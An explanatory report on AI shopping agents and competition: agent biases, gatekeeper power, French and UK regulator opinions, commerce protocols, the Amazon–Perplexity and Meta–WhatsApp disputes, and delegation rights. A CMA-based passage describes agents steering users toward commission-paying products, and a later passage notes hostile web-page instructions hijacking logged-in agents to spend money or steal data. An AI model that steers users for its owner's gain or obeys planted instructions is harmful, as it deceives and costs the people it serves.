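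The formula gives quality little weight and makes the agent very easy to exploit. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, while the worst has a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32. Without any bias, the agent would choose the best only about 1.06 times as often as the worst. But if the worst is listed first and the best fourth, it chooses the worst about 3.5 times as often as the best. This may describe the small models that always chose the first hotel in Kireyev's study fairly well, but probably not GPT-5.4. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality and made the biases equal, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 to 10.6 points. With an unbiased agent, it almost disappeared.

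The buyer's agent can't leave the platform or choose not to buy. A real platform that kept recommending bad products could lose customers to a competitor if they noticed, but Project Deal suggests that they might not notice.

Calling this "collusion" is also debatable, because neither side needs to observe the other or punish it for cheating. Affonso argues that the pattern would be hard to address under competition law, since there is no agreement to prove.

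Position bias alone reduced consumer surplus by 29.4%, more than any other single bias, so agents that ignore list order would remove most of the problem. The operator could also change how it ranks sellers. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* tested a rule that gives providers more opportunities if they have delivered what they promised. The rule improved the agents' choices, and providers kept most of the exposure they had gained by rewriting their profiles.

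Such a rule depends on what the operator records. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory that agents that examine products more thoroughly can leave buyers worse off in the long run if the market has data only on total inspections and purchases. More informative search helped in a special case where the market also had the result of each stage of the search. An operator may still prefer to sell positions in the ranking. The platform in Affonso's simulation earns money only when the winning seller has paid for its position, so it has no financial reason to rank by quality.

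## Who gains market power when agents reach customers

A marketplace can charge sellers a high price for a place in its ranking only if they have few other ways to reach the same customers. A gatekeeper is a company that controls an important route between businesses and their customers, such as a search engine or an app store. The companies behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini could become gatekeepers too, because someone who asks an assistant for running shoes may see three products and never visit a shop.

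The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined this possibility in an opinion of 17 July 2026 (*Avis n° 26-A-05*). It cites a figure from the research firm Sensor Tower that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the worldwide sector in May 2026. The authority counts assistants as agents even if they only recommend products. A large share doesn't prove lasting power, and the news article that the authority cites for the figure reported that ChatGPT had just lost its majority of the market for the first time.

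### Where the power comes from

Default placement favors companies that already own widely used products. Google builds Gemini into Android phones, Microsoft builds Copilot into its office software, and Meta puts its assistant in WhatsApp. Their users get an assistant without looking for one, while a rival has to persuade people to install another. The advantage isn't decisive, since OpenAI and Anthropic became leaders without owning a phone operating system or an office suite.

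**User history.** An assistant that knows someone's shoe size, allergies and past complaints can give better advice than one that doesn't, so the longer people use an assistant, the more they lose by leaving. The French authority found that people often use several assistants side by side, which reduces this lock-in, but that moving data between them is still difficult.

**Control of ranking.** Which products are shown, and in what order, strongly affects what people and their agents buy. When OpenAI let people buy products inside ChatGPT, it said products with this option got no preference in search results. But Marketing Dive reported that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered this option, along with price and quality. Competition between assistants can restrain such practices. Perplexity stopped testing advertisements in early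 2026 because it feared losing users' trust, and Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of them, while OpenAI began testing them in the United States.

A company that wants to offer a shopping assistant can train its own model, download an open one or pay to use another company's. Paying is the easiest option but creates the most dependence, because the supplier can change its prices or terms and may sell a competing assistant. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic switched its business subscribers to usage-based pricing.

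**Influence over standards.** Whoever writes a protocol decides what an agent can ask a shop and what the shop must reveal. Large companies can afford to assign engineers to this work. Newcomers have to follow rules they did not help write.

### What a shop would pay to stay listed

Suppose a shop earns the same profit on every sale. If it leaves an assistant, it loses the sales that came through the assistant, except for customers who find the shop some other way. The most it would pay to stay listed is therefore

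total profit × s × r

where s is the share of its sales that come through the assistant, and r is the share of those sales that it couldn't recover elsewhere. The table applies this to a shop with a yearly profit of €1 million.

| | Small role for the assistant | Large role for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales through the assistant (s) | 5% | 25% |
| Share not recovered elsewhere (r) | 20% | 60% |
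| Most the shop would pay, as a share of profit | 1% | 15% |
| Most the shop would pay, in euros | €10,000 | €150,000 |

The values of s follow the Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, an English summary of the opinion. It estimates that agents send less than 5% of the traffic to shopping sites today and projects 20% to 25% by 2030. These figures measure visits rather than sales and cover all assistants together, so the share of any one assistant would be smaller. The values of r are invented.

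The shop wouldn't necessarily pay the maximum, because the assistant's owner also loses something if the shop leaves. Suppose not having the shop's products would disappoint users and cost the owner €4,000 a year, and the two sides split the total gain from a deal equally. When the assistant plays a small role, the total gain is €14,000. Each side gets €7,000 of that, so the shop pays €3,000. When the assistant plays a large role, the shop pays €73,000 by the same calculation.

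A seller that users would badly miss is in a much stronger position. If the seller's absence would cost the assistant's owner €20,000 and leaving would cost the seller €10,000, splitting the gains from a deal equally would mean the assistant pays the seller €5,000. This may help explain why some large companies feel able to turn agents away. In November 2026 United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon already stopped them from buying on its site, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026).

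A small shop that sells ordinary phone chargers has no such option. If it leaves, the assistant recommends someone else's charger and few customers notice. If all the charger shops left together, they might recover most of their sales, but each would do better by staying while the others left.

The share that a shop can't recover may also grow over time. The French authority points out that when people buy through an agent, the shop no longer sees what they looked at or nearly bought. Without that information, the shop will find it harder to win them back directly.

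### The French opinion

The Autorité de la concurrence concludes that starting an AI agent business is easier than expanding one. A new company can rent or download a model, but it then faces several barriers to growth:

- **Access to users:** established companies can place their agents in products that people already use.
- **Data:** they also have years of usage data, and some have a search engine. This matters less for specialised agents, which may rely on a business client's own files.
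- **Running costs:** these rise with use. The authority cites an estimate that the average complex task for an agent costs $1.20 in 2026, whereas a chatbot's reply cost four cents in 2023.
- **Moving between services:** it is hard to transfer data from one agent to another, or to connect an agent to a large company's products.
- **Unsuitable shopping sites:** fewer than 1% of web pages in France would let an agent recommend a product reliably. This figure comes from Mirakl, which sells a remedy for the problem.

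Most of the risks the authority describes follow from agents becoming the main way people find websites, shops and services. A single answer may satisfy someone who would otherwise have visited several websites, which then lose advertising income and subscriptions. Shops could come to depend on agents that show only a few offers and don't explain how they chose them. Partnerships and advertising could influence agents' answers. An agent's owner could also favour its own services over those of rivals (self-preferencing), for example by recommending its own hotel-booking site.

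These risks are greater when the agent's owner already controls other important services. It could tie its agent to them, keep rival agents out, or price its agent too low for rivals to survive. The authority also worries that one company could control the technical standards, and that personalised agents could become hard to leave. Companies it consulted raised the possibility of price collusion, which could become a concern if agents start to negotiate prices.

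The opinion makes six recommendations:

1. Authorities should fully apply existing law. If something more is necessary, they should first try guidelines and talks with companies, and any new legislation should come from the EU.
2. Competition authorities should watch large technology companies' investments in rival agent developers and partnerships with them, whether users can really choose an agent other than the default, and how agents select and rank services.
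3. Agent developers should have fair access to distribution channels, especially the cloud platforms that offer many companies' models. The European Commission should consider bringing these platforms under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on gatekeepers.
4. Users should be able to compare agents and make informed choices. This requires public education, active consumer protection, technical tests of agents and better coordination between regulators.
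5. Companies should let outside agents work with their services, and let users move to another agent without losing much information or functionality.
6. Companies should develop shopping standards openly and together, so that no dominant company controls them.

The opinion is mainly a forecast. Agents that complete purchases were not yet available in France, and the authority says it is too early to settle on definite scenarios. The opinion relied heavily on about 40 consultation responses and on hearings with companies such as Google, OpenAI and the online shop Cdiscount, all of which have a stake in the outcome. The fifth and sixth recommendations ask companies to open their systems but set no deadline or penalty. Companies that gain from closed systems have little reason to comply unless regulators act on the first three recommendations.

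### Agents that steer their users

*Agentic AI and consumers*, published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on 9 March 2026, warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". The agent may steer people towards products that earn its owner more but suit them less, and personalisation can make this harder to notice.

Suppose an agent manages someone's household bills and finds two equally good broadband contracts. One costs £30 a month, with no commission. The other costs £35 a month and pays a £40 commission to the company that owns the agent. If the agent picks the second, the company gains £40 and the user pays an extra £60 over a year. The user gave the agent this job to avoid comparing contracts, so they are unlikely to discover the cheaper one.

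The CMA presents steering as a risk and does not measure how often it happens. The experiments described earlier make the concern plausible. In the one on sponsored books, a chatbot changed what people chose, and in the one on bargaining agents, people with weaker agents didn't notice their worse deals. An agent can also mislead users when no commission is involved, for instance by searching only a few suppliers without telling them.

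UK consumer law already applies to these cases. A company is responsible for what its agent does, and an agent that misleads or pressures people is likely to break the law. The law firm Ashurst notes in *Free agent?* that the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. But the CMA can punish only steering it detects, so it wants companies to keep records of their agents' actions and disclose any incentives.

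Like the French authority, the CMA wants people to be able to take their data and their agent's "memory" to a competitor. It also favours open technical standards, so that companies compete on services rather than control of the agent. It opposes sweeping new regulation, which it thinks could hold back innovation.

### Shopping and payment protocols

A common format cuts the work of connecting 50 assistants to 50 shops from 2,500 separate links to 100, because each assistant and each shop has to adopt the format only once. The two main shopping protocols are the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google launched with Shopify and several retailers in January 2026, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released in September 2025.

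*Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a UCP purchase works. A shop publishes a file at a fixed address on its website, listing what it supports, such as discounts, delivery options and ways to pay. An agent identifies itself with a similar file. The shop's software works out which functions both sides support and ignores the rest. In Google's demonstration, an agent orders a $35 bouquet, applies a discount code and gets a new total of $31.50. The shop remains the legal seller.

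The protocol also checks that a function's description comes from the organisation that defined it, but as with signed tools, that doesn't make the description reliable.

| | UCP | ACP | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Product search, basket, checkout and order updates | Product listings, checkout and payment | Pays at ordinary online shops |
| Who controls it | A council of ten companies | OpenAI and Stripe developed it | OpenAI, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa as partners |
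| How a shop takes part | It publishes a file | It applies and submits its catalogue | It accepts the card payment and doesn't block agents |
| What the assistant's owner charges | Google charged shops nothing for Gemini sales in January 2026 | OpenAI charged 4% on purchases inside ChatGPT | OpenAI takes no cut for now |

Anyone may use the code of UCP or ACP for free, so the charges come from the assistants, not the protocols. Other protocols handle payment, including Google's AP2, which works with UCP; Coinbase's x402, for cryptocurrency; and one from Alipay in China. Shopify also lets agents that operate a web browser place an order once the buyer confirms it, according to Southern (2026), in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*.

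UCP's council reviews proposals, sets the protocol's direction and manages its code (Bacudo, 2026). Its founding members are Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined in April 2026, leaving six seats free (Universal Commerce Protocol, 2026). Ten companies with competing interests are less likely to favour Google than Google alone would be, but nearly all of them are large and none represents consumers. Outsiders can contribute code, and Handa (2026) counts more than 112 contributors since January, but the council decides what to accept.

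Companies on the UCP council don't have to let agents buy on their own sites. Amazon is a member and still blocks purchases by outside agents.

Adoption is hard to judge. Rijo reported in September 2026 that only 26 sites had adopted UCP, although the protocol's backers include some of the largest American retailers. Jarboe (2026) reported the same month in *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* that orders from AI shopping had grown 15-fold on Shopify, though they could still be a small share of all orders if they grew from a very small base. Jarboe also reported that tests had found checkouts, product data and refunds unready for agents.

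PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. That would limit the power of any one protocol's owner, but shops would have to support several systems, which is harder for small ones.

### What became of Instant Checkout

OpenAI's first attempt to handle purchases itself, Instant Checkout, lasted about six months. It opened on 29 September 2025 and let Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to add more than a million Shopify merchants soon.

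In January 2026 a Shopify spokesperson said that merchants would pay OpenAI 4% of each sale made through ChatGPT's checkout, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*. Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee* (2026) reported that merchants could opt out and that Gemini and Copilot carried no such fee at the time. Merchants also had to pay for card processing, commonly 2.9% plus 30 cents, according to Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*. On a $50 sale, the two charges total $3.75, or 7.5%.

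The bargaining example shows when a shop should accept the extra 4%. If the shop normally makes $5 on a $50 sale, the fee takes $2 of that profit, so paying it makes sense only if at least 40% of the shop's ChatGPT customers would otherwise not buy from it. Many shops probably didn't meet that threshold in early 2026, when people could easily find a product in ChatGPT and buy it on the shop's own site.

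OpenAI found that many people researched products in ChatGPT but didn't buy them there, according to TechRound, which also reports that only about a dozen Shopify merchants were using AI tools of this kind. On 24 March, OpenAI said the first version of its checkout had not been flexible enough. It said it would let merchants use their own checkouts and concentrate on helping people find products.

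OpenAI's documentation still listed Instant Checkout as available to approved partners, TechInformed reported, and merchants could still use ACP to connect to ChatGPT in other ways. Some retailers built their own apps inside ChatGPT, though most of these apps appear to send customers to the retailer's site to pay, according to Forrester.

The episode is evidence that a large audience doesn't automatically let an assistant's owner charge for sales. But OpenAI gave up only the checkout and kept control over which products people see, which may be more valuable.

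OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, initially for American subscribers to its Pro plan. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed, which would help settle disputes. According to Constantin, OpenAI expects users to eventually set limits and let the agent buy on its own.

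OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) stresses that businesses can accept these payments with their existing systems. A shop no longer has to join an OpenAI programme, which should make the wallet easier to spread than Instant Checkout was, although the shop's fraud software may still reject an agent's order. Because shops don't have to join, OpenAI may have to charge any later fee to someone else, such as the card network or the user.

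### Do agents open closed platforms?

Marro and Torr (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that agents will weaken today's dominant platforms. Platforms keep users partly by making it hard to connect to rivals or move data out. An agent can translate between two companies' data formats, which used to require custom software. If a platform offers no connection for outside software, the agent can use the website as a person would. A trader could have an agent copy a whole catalogue to a second marketplace and keep both up to date, which would make it much easier to leave the first.

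Marro and Torr claim that open access is effectively unavoidable, and they support this with results from WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites. Agents' success rate rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human rate of 78%. This shows that agents can operate most websites, but not that the owners will let them. WeChat logged out users whose assistants tapped through the app, and other companies block agents or ban them in their terms of service. Marro and Torr acknowledge these defences and call the law ambiguous, so their claim seems too strong, at least for services that require an account.

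Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, make the opposing case. They study specialist AI companies, such as makers of accounting or legal software, that let a general assistant call their product through an open protocol like MCP. The assistant's owner can still harm such a company without breaking any agreement:

- It can build the same function into its own assistant.
- It can send users' requests to a competitor, or change which tool the assistant tries first.
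- It can learn from watching which functions people request and where they fail, then use this to replace the supplier.

Open protocols make it easy for a supplier to connect to an assistant, but they don't give the supplier any right to the assistant's customers. Hydari and Muzaffar point to the 2023 ChatGPT plugins, which outside companies built and OpenAI later discontinued. They advise suppliers not to depend on a single assistant, and to keep control of things that are hard to copy, such as professional sign-off and official records. For a shop, the equivalents might be reliable delivery, repairs and a brand that people ask for by name.

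Their argument rests on economic theory and selected cases, so it shows what an owner could do, not how often owners do it. Copying through data is less of a threat to large companies because, by default, the main AI providers don't train on business customers' data. But an owner can still watch which tools people use without training on their data.

The two arguments are partly compatible. Agents could weaken Amazon's hold on shoppers and strengthen OpenAI's at the same time. Marro and Torr accept that lock-in could move from platforms to agents, and recommend open-source agents and logs that show which services an agent considered. The main disagreement is over whether people will switch between assistants as easily as agents can switch between shops. Several measurements would help to settle it:

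| What to measure | Result that suggests open markets | Result that suggests new gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Switching when a better assistant appears | Many people move and take their history with them | Most stay with the default |
| Fees as assistants' share of sales grows | Fees stay near the cost of the service | Fees rise as shops become more dependent |
| Ranking of equally good products | It doesn't depend on the owner's business interests | The owner's services and partners move up |
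| Sales lost by a seller that leaves an assistant | Most buyers find it elsewhere | Most buyers go to a competitor |

The early evidence on fees supports the optimists, since OpenAI's 4% charge attracted few merchants and its new wallet takes no cut. But assistants still send shops little traffic, and a company that expects its assistant to become indispensable has good reason to charge nothing while it grows.

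Researchers could start measuring how assistants rank options now. The Autorité de la concurrence asked ChatGPT and Gemini 350 shopping questions and 200 follow-ups, recorded the sources they cited, and published its data and code. It warns that the results have no statistical significance. A larger study, repeated every few months, could show whether an assistant starts to favour its owner's services or companies that pay the owner.

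United's decision to block agents makes it possible to measure lost sales. If its bookings fall relative to those of similar airlines that admit agents, the difference would give a rough value for s × r. The test would cover only bookings that agents make themselves, because an assistant could still recommend United and send the traveller to its website.

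## What courts and regulators have decided about access for agents

United can try to detect and block agents, but one that looks like an ordinary browser may still get through. Amazon has spent a year trying to establish that US law forbids such access. In Europe, AI companies have instead sought an order requiring Meta to allow their assistants on WhatsApp.

### Amazon against Perplexity

In October 2025 the AI company Perplexity released its Comet browser to the general public. Comet's agent, the Assistant, can find and buy products on Amazon for a logged-in user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step, and only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon.

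Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to label Comet's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately avoiding identification and of claiming broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details. Amazon also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for instance by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery.

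Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. On 9 March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The judge held that a customer's permission was not enough if Amazon had refused access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

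The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's site. MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Perplexity argued it no more accesses Amazon than Apple does when someone shops using Safari. Amazon described the users as intermediaries between Perplexity and Amazon's site. At the June hearing, one judge suggested another analogy, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in.

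On 4 August the Ninth Circuit accepted Perplexity's view and lifted the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court read "whoever" to mean a person and held that the Assistant is a tool, so it was the user, whose browser had sent every request, who accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make people criminals for using an AI browser.

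The Ninth Circuit had earlier ruled, in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, against a company that caused messages to appear on Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the court distinguished that case because the messages had not first passed through a user's computer. The judges also found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing and its other evidence of harm weak, including the claim that the Assistant might not pick the best price.

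Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against dangerous agents. The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). It had ruled only on the injunction, so the case then went back to the district court.

### What Amazon can still try

The August ruling covers only the two anti-hacking laws. The court said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon took this route on 21 September, when it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. As of early December, no court appears to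 have ruled on the amended complaint.

A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ, a company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit ruled in hiQ's favour under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

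If users are the ones accessing the site, they may also be the ones breaking its rules. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this possibility in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, and asks whether Amazon could bring claims against Perplexity's users. A shop has good commercial reasons not to sue its customers, but it could close their accounts.

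### Agents that nobody directs step by step

The court relied on the facts that a user had told Comet's Assistant to carry out specific acts and that the user's computer had contacted Amazon. Cooley points out that the result might differ if an agent had more autonomy, or if the AI company controlled it more closely or contacted the website from its own servers. The table applies the court's reasoning to other designs, and only the first row comes from the ruling.

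| Agent | What directs it | What contacts the website | Who accesses the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet's Assistant | A user's request for a specific task | The user's computer | The user |
| An OpenClaw agent that reorders supplies whenever they run low | A standing instruction | The user's computer | Probably the user |
| An agent that runs in its developer's cloud | A user's request | The developer's servers | Possibly the developer |
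| An agent that another company's agent has hired | Another agent | Servers of either company | Unclear |

Autonomy also makes intent harder to establish. The CFAA requires intentional access, and at the hearing a judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to Stockopedia. The court could avoid the question because Comet's users clearly meant to visit Amazon. But no user sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face in July 2026. If an agent is only a tool, a plaintiff or prosecutor has to identify a person or company that intended the break-in, and there may not be one. A victim might still sue for negligence, since the Ninth Circuit left such claims open.

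The route a request takes is also a poor guide to safety. A developer could reduce its legal risk by moving its agent's browser from the cloud to the user's laptop, but the agent would be just as easy to hijack, and the website's owner would find it harder to tell the agent from the user.

### Meta's ban on rival assistants

Meta welcomed AI companies onto WhatsApp before excluding them, whereas Amazon never invited Perplexity's agent. In May 2022 Meta opened an interface that lets businesses of all sizes exchange messages with WhatsApp users. Schrepel (2026) reports in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* that the assistant Luzia joined in April 2023, that Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity had joined by April 2025, and that from November 2024 Meta charged nothing for their replies to users.

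On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its WhatsApp terms to ban general-purpose assistants. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp. This left Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one on the service.

The European Commission opened an investigation in December and warned in February that it might order Meta to restore access. On 4 March Meta let the assistants return for a fee, which Schrepel puts at between 4.9 and 13.23 cents a message, depending on the user's country. An assistant that sends a user ten replies a day would owe Meta between €14.70 and €39.69 over 30 days. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, the EU's competition chief, Ribera (2026), said rivals couldn't sustain such a fee, so in practice they were still locked out.

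On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms from before the ban, including free access, within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Interim measures like this one require an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. The Commission had used this power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. If Meta disobeys, it faces a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

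Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for. The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the decision shows that Meta had also argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that the assistants strained its systems, and that the fee had restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments.

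The first argument would probably have been stronger under the traditional test, set by the *Bronner* judgment of 1998. Under *Bronner*, a dominant company that refuses to share its infrastructure breaks the law only if, among other things, rivals have no substitute for it. ChatGPT has its own app and website. But in the *Android Auto* judgment of 2025, the EU's Court of Justice dropped that condition for infrastructure that a company has developed for others to use. Schrepel examined 676 Commission decisions and found that the WhatsApp decision is the only one to cite *Android Auto*.

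The Commission also held that Meta could not argue that sharing would discourage investment, because Meta had already invested and chosen to let others in. That reasoning makes sense for WhatsApp, but it could discourage other companies from opening their platforms at all, or lead them to admit outsiders only under contracts that expire. Schrepel notes that the decision doesn't establish what fee, if any, Meta could lawfully charge.

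Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. The court appears not to have ruled yet, and an appeal does not by itself suspend the order. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* suggests that Meta could argue that there was no urgency or no risk of irreparable harm. Such a challenge succeeded in 2001, when an EU judge suspended the Commission's interim order against the data company IMS Health.

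### A right to delegate

The WhatsApp order lets people chat with a rival assistant inside the app, but it does not let them have an agent operate their WhatsApp account, which would be closer to what Comet does on Amazon. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose a rule for agents that operate users' accounts. People could authorise an agent to do what they are already allowed to do in their own accounts, but no more, and could withdraw this permission at any time. The agent would act in the user's name and could not evade security checks, ignore rate limits or expose other people's data.

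They argue that the right would encourage investment. An AI company may have to spend money to make its agent work well on a particular platform. If the platform can later block the agent, it can demand a large share of the gains, so the company may never invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Suppose adapting an agent costs €60 and creates €100 of value. If the platform can threaten to block the agent and bargains for half of that value, the agent's side gets €50, which doesn't cover the cost. A guaranteed right of access solves this but creates another problem. Suppose the agent also causes €30 of harm, of which only €5 falls on the agent's side, and a €10 safety measure would prevent all of it. The agent's side won't pay for the measure because it costs €10 and saves them only €5.

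Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation. A platform could not refuse an agent just for being automated if the agent met verifiable standards for security, user authorisation and record-keeping, but it could still refuse agents that did not. The table compares the three arrangements in this example.

| Who controls access | Agent adapted? | Safety measure? | Gain to the agent's side | Harm to others | Total gain |
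|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | No | No | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| The user | Yes | No | €35 | €25 | €10 |
| The user, if the agent is certified | Yes | Yes | €30 | €0 | €30 |

But certification costs money. If it cost €20, the total gain would fall to €10, no better than under user control. If it cost more than €30, nobody would adapt the agent. A platform could also avoid the hold-up problem by signing a long-term contract before the AI company invests. Zhang and Xu's model is more general than this example, but its simulations are illustrative and don't estimate what would happen on Amazon or WhatsApp. They accept that platform control may be better where privacy or harm to third parties matters most.

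### The platforms' replies

Amazon's objections to Muse, an assistant Meta launched in September 2026, cover most of the arguments for letting platforms decide on agents' access. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the assistant. According to Constantin, Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them.

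Security is the strongest objection to giving agents access, because a hostile instruction on a web page could make a logged-in agent spend its user's money. Amazon's original complaint cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet's Assistant to steal data (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). In November 2026, Perplexity also faced a class action over whether a Comet privacy setting works (Chen, 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*). These are allegations, and the Ninth Circuit found Amazon's security evidence unpersuasive, though it was judging one agent on an early record.

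Fraud is harder to detect when software operates an account, because legitimate agents can produce the signs a shop may look for, such as unusually fast clicks or a sudden change in what a customer buys. This is a good reason to require agents to identify themselves, but a weaker reason to ban agents that do.

Some of the problems that platforms cite are technical, since agents can load far more pages than people do, and others are commercial. Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalised product pages. Its advertising business is worth $69 billion, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, and advertisers may pay less if people stop looking at those pages. A delegation right could require agents to respect traffic limits, but requiring them to protect a shop's advertising income would defeat much of the right's purpose.

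The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported Perplexity's position in court, argues more broadly for user control. It fears that a wide reading of hacking laws would also threaten journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study platforms.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) could settle some of these disputes in advance, because it imposes duties on gatekeepers without requiring proof of abuse in each case. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* notes that the Commission used ordinary competition law against Meta, even though Meta is already a gatekeeper for WhatsApp. The DMA's specific duty for messaging apps is to connect with rival messaging apps, which doesn't clearly help an AI assistant.

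Other parts of the act can apply to AI. It covers operating systems and "virtual assistants", a category that predates ChatGPT but might include it. In July 2026 the Commission adopted two decisions on access to Google's services. The one on Android concerns phone features that Google's own AI uses and rivals want to use. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the required changes.

The DMA required the Commission to report on a review of the act by 3 May 2026, and the consultation for that review asked about AI. The review does not appear to have led to any new duty for AI assistants so far. The French authority's suggestion to bring cloud platforms under the act could be carried out without new legislation, because cloud computing is already a covered service. A new category for AI agents would need an amendment, which could take years.

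### The power to exclude

An operator needs the power to exclude unsafe agents, but it can use the same power against rivals. Suppose an agent would bring a marketplace €5 in commission per user, cause €2 of fraud and cost it €4 in lost advertising. If fraud were the only concern, the marketplace would gain €3 per user by admitting the agent. The lost advertising turns that gain into a €1 loss, so the marketplace does better by refusing the agent, and it can truthfully cite fraud as a reason.

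Meta has been on both sides of this conflict. It cited technical strain when it kept rival assistants out of WhatsApp, and it declined to remove Amazon from Muse when Amazon cited security. A company's view of who should control access is therefore weak evidence of which rule would be safer.

There are several ways to limit the power without abolishing it. The table shows what each might have required in the two disputes.

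| Remedy | WhatsApp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral admission criteria | Meta AI meets the same conditions as ChatGPT | Amazon admits any agent that meets its published security rules |
| Independent certification | An outside body tests whether assistants overload the system | An outside body tests how Comet and Muse handle passwords |
| Appeal rights | An excluded assistant gets a ruling within weeks | Perplexity or Meta contests a block without a lawsuit |
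| Duty to share incident data | Meta documents the strain on its systems | Amazon documents the fraud and data theft that agents caused |

**Neutral criteria** are the least burdensome remedy, but they can still put rivals at a disadvantage. If Meta charged its own assistant the WhatsApp fee, the money would stay within Meta, while a rival paying the same fee would lose it. The criteria therefore have to cover price as well as safety. The DMA offers a possible model for the safety criteria. It allows a gatekeeper to restrict access to protect the integrity of its operating system, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, and the gatekeeper has to justify them.

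Certification moves the decision about access to someone who doesn't compete with the agent, though the certifier has to run real tests, which TRUSTe often failed to do for websites. Certification works better for single agents than for populations, because a thousand certified purchasing agents can still rush to the same supplier. The operator would need to keep emergency power to slow or block certified agents, and somebody would have to check how it used that power.

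Appeals could provide this check if they were fast. The Commission's order came almost eight months after Meta announced its ban, which is a long time in the market for AI assistants. Under a faster process, an operator could block an agent immediately, but would have to give reasons within a day or two and lift the block after a fixed period unless an independent reviewer extended it. For less serious risks, the operator could slow the agent during the appeal rather than block it. The reviewer might need to see some evidence in confidence, because attackers could use a detailed public explanation to avoid detection.

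The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain account suspensions, and most platforms must also handle complaints about them. It is less clear whether these rules help someone if a platform blocks their agent but leaves their account open.

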